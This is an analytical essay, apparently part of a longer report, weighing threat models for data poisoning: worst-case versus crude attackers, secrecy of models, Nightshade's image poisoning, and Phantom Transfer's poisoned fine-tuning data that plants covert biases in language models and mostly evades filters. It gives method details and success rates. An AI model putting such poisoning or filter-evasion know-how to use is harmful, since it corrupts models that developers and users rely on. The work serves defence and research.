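| Study | Getting the data in | Filtering | Effect on a model | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Estimated from domain prices and past edits | Not tested | Shown for one image model | Not tested |
| Souly and colleagues | Assumed | Not tested | Shown up to 13 billion parameters | Further clean pretraining only |
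| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Simulated | Measured for one set of filters | Shown up to 1.3 billion parameters | Effect mostly lost in the larger models |

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used these routes. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now delivered different images. In the 2018 dataset, for which they had the original files, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who showed advertisements on it. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the domains with altered images and found nothing malicious.

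That search ended in August 2022, before the paper made the attack method public. For LAION-400M, the researchers also lacked the original pictures and could compare only numerical summaries of their content, so they might have missed a picture with small, computed changes.

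## The case for studying the strongest attacker

Researchers who study the strongest attacker argue that this is a sound way to test defences, whoever the attackers turn out to be, and that expert methods will spread to people who aren't experts. They can't cite past incidents in support, because nobody has documented a real attacker who used optimized poison.

### One test for every attacker

Suppose a company accepts at most 100 training images from outsiders. Let S be the set of all batches of images that an outsider could submit within that limit. The most damage anyone can do is

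max A(θ(P)) over all P in S

where A is again the score for how well the model trained on the poisons P serves the attacker. A crude attacker's batch also belongs to S, so it can't do more damage than the maximum. If the company can tolerate the maximum, it doesn't need to know whether its attackers compute gradients or guess.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* applies this reasoning to evasion. It gives the attacker full access to an intrusion detector, which it concedes is highly unrealistic, and argues that a design that works under these harsh conditions will be even more valuable in realistic ones.

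Researchers rarely know the true maximum, though. They run the best attack they have, and a better one might do more damage. In the intrusion detection paper, for example, the preferred detector is a small network with about 30 input features and no special defence. At the largest changes tested, attacks succeeded against it less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for deeper networks trained on examples of attacks. The paper attributes this partly to the many gradients in such a network that are exactly zero, which give the attack no direction to follow.

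An attacker who makes random changes doesn't need a gradient to find a direction. The paper repeats the view that simple changes made without gradients are the most practical attacks in this field, but all three attacks in its tests use gradients. The tests therefore don't show whether its detector is hard to fool in general or only with gradients.

A more serious objection is that crude attackers may not stay inside S. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* provides evidence from evasion attacks. The researchers attacked a model Gmail uses when scanning attachments, then developed a defence that Google deployed. Against this defence, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes of a file succeeded only 20% of the time. But large random changes could still defeat it, and a malware writer can make them because a malicious file doesn't have to resemble the original.

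Poisoning has the same problem. A defence against invisible changes to correctly labelled pictures would not have protected against the labellers in the 2022 survey who sabotaged their work.

Defenders of worst-case testing can reply that S was too small, and that the company should also test false labels, larger budgets and every other route into its data. They are right, but the company then needs a separate test for each route and each budget, which removes much of the convenience that made the argument attractive.

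### Secrets and keys

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key, which the army can easily change, has to stay secret. Applied to poisoning, Kerckhoffs's principle means that a defence should work against an attacker who knows the model, the training procedure and the filters. Attackers may learn these details from former employees, leaked documents or the company's own publications.

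Google had published the model that Gmail was using, so anyone could have had the white-box access that critics call unrealistic. With that access, changing 13 bytes fooled the model in 90% of cases.

One objection is that secrecy still makes attacks harder. When the researchers tested a privately retrained version of the Gmail model, an attacker who used one substitute model and changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, down from 90% with full access. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* cites a similar drop in other evasion tests, from 100% to 33% or less. An attacker who fails about two times out of three may well look for an easier victim.

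But attackers can often make up for missing knowledge with more computation. In the Gmail tests, training more substitute models brought the success rate close to that of a direct attack. Keeping the model private therefore increased the computing time an attacker needed, and computing gets cheaper every year. Secrecy is useful when the secret is small and easy to replace. The defence Google deployed relies on a small secret key, and it held up much better against attackers with hundreds of substitute models. This is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended, since everybody may know how the defence works as long as the key stays secret.

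Some poisons hardly depend on secrets about training, which should be harder to uncover in a poisoning attack because the attacker can't query a model that doesn't exist yet. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned fine-tuning data that made language models favour a chosen person, country or religion. The poisons worked on models from several developers, including models unrelated to the one that had written the data, so keeping its choice of model secret would have given a company little protection.

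The researchers also tested the opposite case, in which the defender knows everything. One filter, given a full description of the attack and its target, caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as it would have flagged in clean data. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 still named Ronald Reagan in 64% of answers to questions such as who its favourite president was, compared with 80% when the researchers had removed examples at random. None of the 11 defences they applied to the data reliably stopped the attack, although a classifier trained on actual poisons stopped it for one of four targets.

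Checking the finished model worked better, at least for the simple version of the attack. When the researchers questioned poisoned models directly, an AI judge found something wrong every time, but it also flagged 30% of the clean models' answers. These checks did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

Unless otherwise stated, *Phantom Transfer* used entirely poisoned datasets, and the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. An attacker who controls most of a company's fine-tuning data is closer to an insider than to a stranger who runs a website. The paper is therefore strong evidence that knowing an attack doesn't guarantee a working filter, but it provides only weak evidence about what outsiders can do.

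### Nightshade

Once somebody turns an optimized poisoning method into a program, people can use it without understanding the math. Nightshade, a free application for Windows and Mac, alters pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong thing. The University of Chicago team that developed it offers it to artists and companies who don't want AI developers to train on their work without permission.

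*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. To corrupt the word "dog", the program starts with a real captioned picture of a dog and uses a public image generator to make a typical picture of something else, such as a cat. Then, much as in feature collision, it changes the dog picture slightly until its features resemble those of the cat picture. A model that trains on enough of these altered pictures produces cats when a user asks for dogs. The calculation takes about a minute and a half per picture on one graphics processor.

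Shan and colleagues also ran a crude attack on the same task, a comparison that the studies of cheap access lacked. The crude attack put dog captions on pictures of cats and needed 750 pictures to succeed about 85% of the time. Nightshade needed about 100 to do as well against Stable Diffusion XL, one of the same models.

The gap widens if the developer screens the data. A common filter measures how well each caption fits its picture. When set to discard 10% of clean data, it caught 89% of the crude poisons but only 47% of Nightshade's. To get 750 pictures past this filter, a crude attacker would have to submit about 6,800. A Nightshade user would have to submit about 190 to get 100 through, and those would take roughly five hours to compute.

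Artists have good reason to use the program because it takes them little extra effort. They can download it instead of acquiring the expertise themselves, and they were going to post pictures anyway.

Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* gives more than 8.8 million downloads for Nightshade and Glaze combined. Glaze is an earlier tool from the laboratory that made Nightshade, and it makes an artist's style harder to copy. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* puts Glaze alone at almost seven million. If both counts date from about the same time, Nightshade accounts for roughly two million. Nobody seems to have counted how many altered pictures artists have posted, or how many of those developers have collected.

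The evidence that Nightshade could damage a commercial model comes from its developers' own training runs, in which they poisoned four image generators. An attacker doesn't need a copy of the victim's model, since 200 poisons computed on one model succeeded at least 72% of the time against another. Training on clean data doesn't quickly remove the effect either. When the developers poisoned a model with 500 pictures and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still worked 84% of the time.

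But these training runs were small. In the tests on existing models, the developer added only 100,000 clean pictures, so 100 poisons made up 0.1% of the new data. In the runs from scratch, a successful attack needed about two poisons for every 100 clean pictures related to the word. The table applies that rate to LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures that developers often use.

| Word | Clean pictures related to it | Poisons needed at 2% |
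|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | 280,000 | 5,600 |
| Dragon | 620,000 | 12,000 |
| Portrait | 20 million | 390,000 |

Thousands of artists could produce 5,600 pictures, but they would probably have to coordinate, because in the experiments all the poisoned pictures for a word pushed the model towards the same substitute. If one artist's dog pictures push it towards cats and another's push it towards cakes, the two effects may partly cancel out, though the paper doesn't test this.

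Ben Zhao, who created the tool, makes the bolder claim in the University of Chicago Magazine that a model with 500 poisoned prompts is useless for anything but random pixels. Shan and colleagues saw a similar result with 100 poisons for each word. But poisoning 500 words at that rate takes 50,000 poisons, which is a third of the training set if the clean data was the same 100,000 pictures as in the other tests. Critics of poisoning research complain about budgets like this.

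None of these accounts names a commercial model that Nightshade has damaged. There is also direct evidence that a developer could defend against it. *LightShed*, a study of a tool built to undo such protections, reports that the tool detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms and can strip out the alterations. According to the University of Cambridge, the tool learned what the alterations look like from publicly available poisoned examples.

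Shan and colleagues anticipated that companies might detect Nightshade pictures, and argued that if a company leaves those pictures out of its training data, the artists have what they wanted. *LightShed* weakens this argument, because a company that can remove the poison can train on the cleaned pictures. The company would still have to scan everything it collects, which for a large dataset means hundreds of millions of pictures.

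Distributing Nightshade to millions of people gave defenders all the examples they needed. A criminal who kept a similar tool private would avoid this but lose the help of those millions of users. Nightshade is therefore good evidence that optimized poisoning can spread to people without expertise, but it is much less certain that the poison still works once the program is widely available.

### Stronger attackers in the future

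Past attackers may be a poor guide to future ones. Even *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* makes exceptions for banks, for companies that supply models to many customers, and for governments, whose adversaries are other states with enormous resources. It also predicts that if a company improves only its ordinary security, an attack on its models will eventually become the easiest way in. This prediction is based on reasoning about incentives, and the paper has no data on states that poison models.

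According to TechRadar, models in hospitals, banks and government agencies often depend on narrower datasets and go through fewer security checks than commercial chatbots, so they may attract attackers with more specific aims than degrading a chatbot.

Insiders already have knowledge and access that outsiders lack. An employee may know the filters and have permission to change the data, and a contractor may write a large part of it. Draganov and colleagues had this kind of threat in mind. They use the term "secret loyalties" for models that covertly advance a particular actor's interests. Their heavily poisoned datasets are more realistic for an insider than for an outsider.

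AI agents might also make optimized poisoning cheaper by doing the expert's work, since most of its cost is skilled labour. This is an inference, as none of the studies discussed here measures the effect. But agents can also help with crude attacks, by writing thousands of varied fake comments or managing hundreds of accounts. If both kinds of attack become cheaper at the same rate, attackers may have no new reason to switch to optimized ones.

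The best objection to preparing for strong attackers is that they usually have other options. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* discusses an attacker who subtly alters a medical scan so that an AI system misses a cancer. Someone with that much access could simply change the patient's record. Likewise, an insider who can replace a training set may be able to replace the model.

One argument for studying harder attacks is that easier ones may be easier to trace. A doctor can notice a false record, and a company can compare a replaced model with its backup, but if a model learned a bias from approved data, there is no clean original to compare it with. This argument is plausible, but there is no evidence on how often attackers would do the extra work to hide an attack.

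A better reason to study strong attacks early is that it gives defenders time to prepare. The researchers who attacked Gmail's model had permission from the Gmail team, helped put a defence in place before they published, and kept their attack code private. Google would not have had this head start if criminals had found the weakness first. Widely used datasets can circulate for years, so a developer who discovers a poisoning method late may already have trained several models on the bad data.

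### What a defence costs

A company that protects itself against an attack that never comes wastes money and may make its product worse. For this reason, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper from AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, argues that most applications have no immediate need for models that an adversary can't easily subvert. These robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

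The paper compares the cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let a be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. The paper assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model handles attacks as accurately as anything else. If training costs nothing extra, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

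z = rpa / (rp + 1 − p)

For a model that is 95% accurate, this gives:

| Inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Equal | 0.95 points |
| 0.01% | Equal | 0.0095 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times | 0.94 points |
| 1% | 100 times | 48 points |

The first row is the paper's own example. If attacks are rare and do no more harm than ordinary errors, almost any loss of accuracy from a defence is too much. A bank that loses 100 times as much to a fraudster as to an ordinary mistake can justify a defence at a much lower rate of attack than if the two losses were equal.

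The result also depends on the defence. One standard defence in the Gmail study reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%. If an attack did no more harm than any other error, that defence would be worthwhile only if over 2% of files were attacks. The defence that Google deployed had little effect on accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file, so even a rare attack could justify it. Defences may be harder to justify in intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense* describes most defences against gradient attacks as requiring a lot of resources for little benefit.

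The formula is harder to apply to poisoning because a tiny share of outsiders may attempt it and still affect a large share of the answers.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* puts the probability of poisoning at about zero. It calls poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge and "impractical" for fully informed ones. These ratings are the authors' judgements about an average company, based partly on the argument that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could put the effort to better use elsewhere. That argument is quite convincing for a company with private data, but the experiments with expired domains and 250 documents suggest that an attacker may not have to alter much when a developer trains on the open web.

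The paper recommends cheaper measures first. A company can attach a cryptographic signature to each example and its label, so that any later change is obvious, and it can restore an older copy of the data after an attack. These measures protect data the company has already collected. If a picture was poisoned before the company downloaded it, the signature only shows that the picture hasn't changed since. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could still corrupt the source or get hired as a labeller.

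These are all objections to deploying expensive defences, and the paper does not extend them to research. It argues that laboratory attacks are useful because they reveal what models learn and why users should trust them. It expresses doubt that such work will improve real systems, and recommends separate benchmarks with more realistic attackers. The Gmail study did improve a real system, but its researchers also started from a real system, as the critics had asked.

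### A range of attackers

Researchers don't have to choose between the crude attacker and the strongest one. They can test the same defence against several attackers and report all the results. The Gmail study came close to this, with random changes, one substitute model, many substitute models and full access. For a filter that screens training data, the tests could look like this:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Test |
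|---|---|---|
| Crude | How to submit data | False labels or repeated text, in growing quantities |
| Patient | Roughly what the filter looks for | The same poison, with more variety and fewer submissions per account |
| Skilled outsider | Similar data and some surrogate models | Optimized poison computed on the surrogates |
| Informed | Everything except a replaceable secret, such as a key | Poison designed to pass this filter |
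| Fully informed | Everything | The most damaging poison that anyone can find |

Each test should report how much poisoned data the attacker needed and how much damage it did, because a pass or fail result depends on how much the researchers chose to allow. If the skilled outsider needs nearly as many poisoned examples as the crude attacker, optimization adds little. If the informed attacker does far better than the skilled outsider, the company is relying heavily on keeping information secret and should check how well it does so.

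Testing a defence against only simple attacks or only sophisticated ones can mislead a developer. Two of the filters that Draganov and colleagues used caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor attack, and a developer who had run only that test would have trusted them. Against *Phantom Transfer*, the same types of filter caught less than 6%. A language model wrote the poisons for that attack without using gradients, so the most damaging poison for a given filter isn't always an optimized one. Conversely, testing the Gmail defence with only small, carefully chosen changes would not have revealed that large random ones could get through.

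The crude tests are cheap enough for a small company to run itself. The later ones need experts, but researchers can run them once on a widely used filter and publish the results. A company's position determines which results should influence its spending. An email provider that receives large numbers of false reports every month should fix the problems in the first row of the table before it pays for work on the last. A supplier whose model thousands of other companies download and fine-tune has more reason to pay for work on the last row, because a single poisoning could reach all of them.
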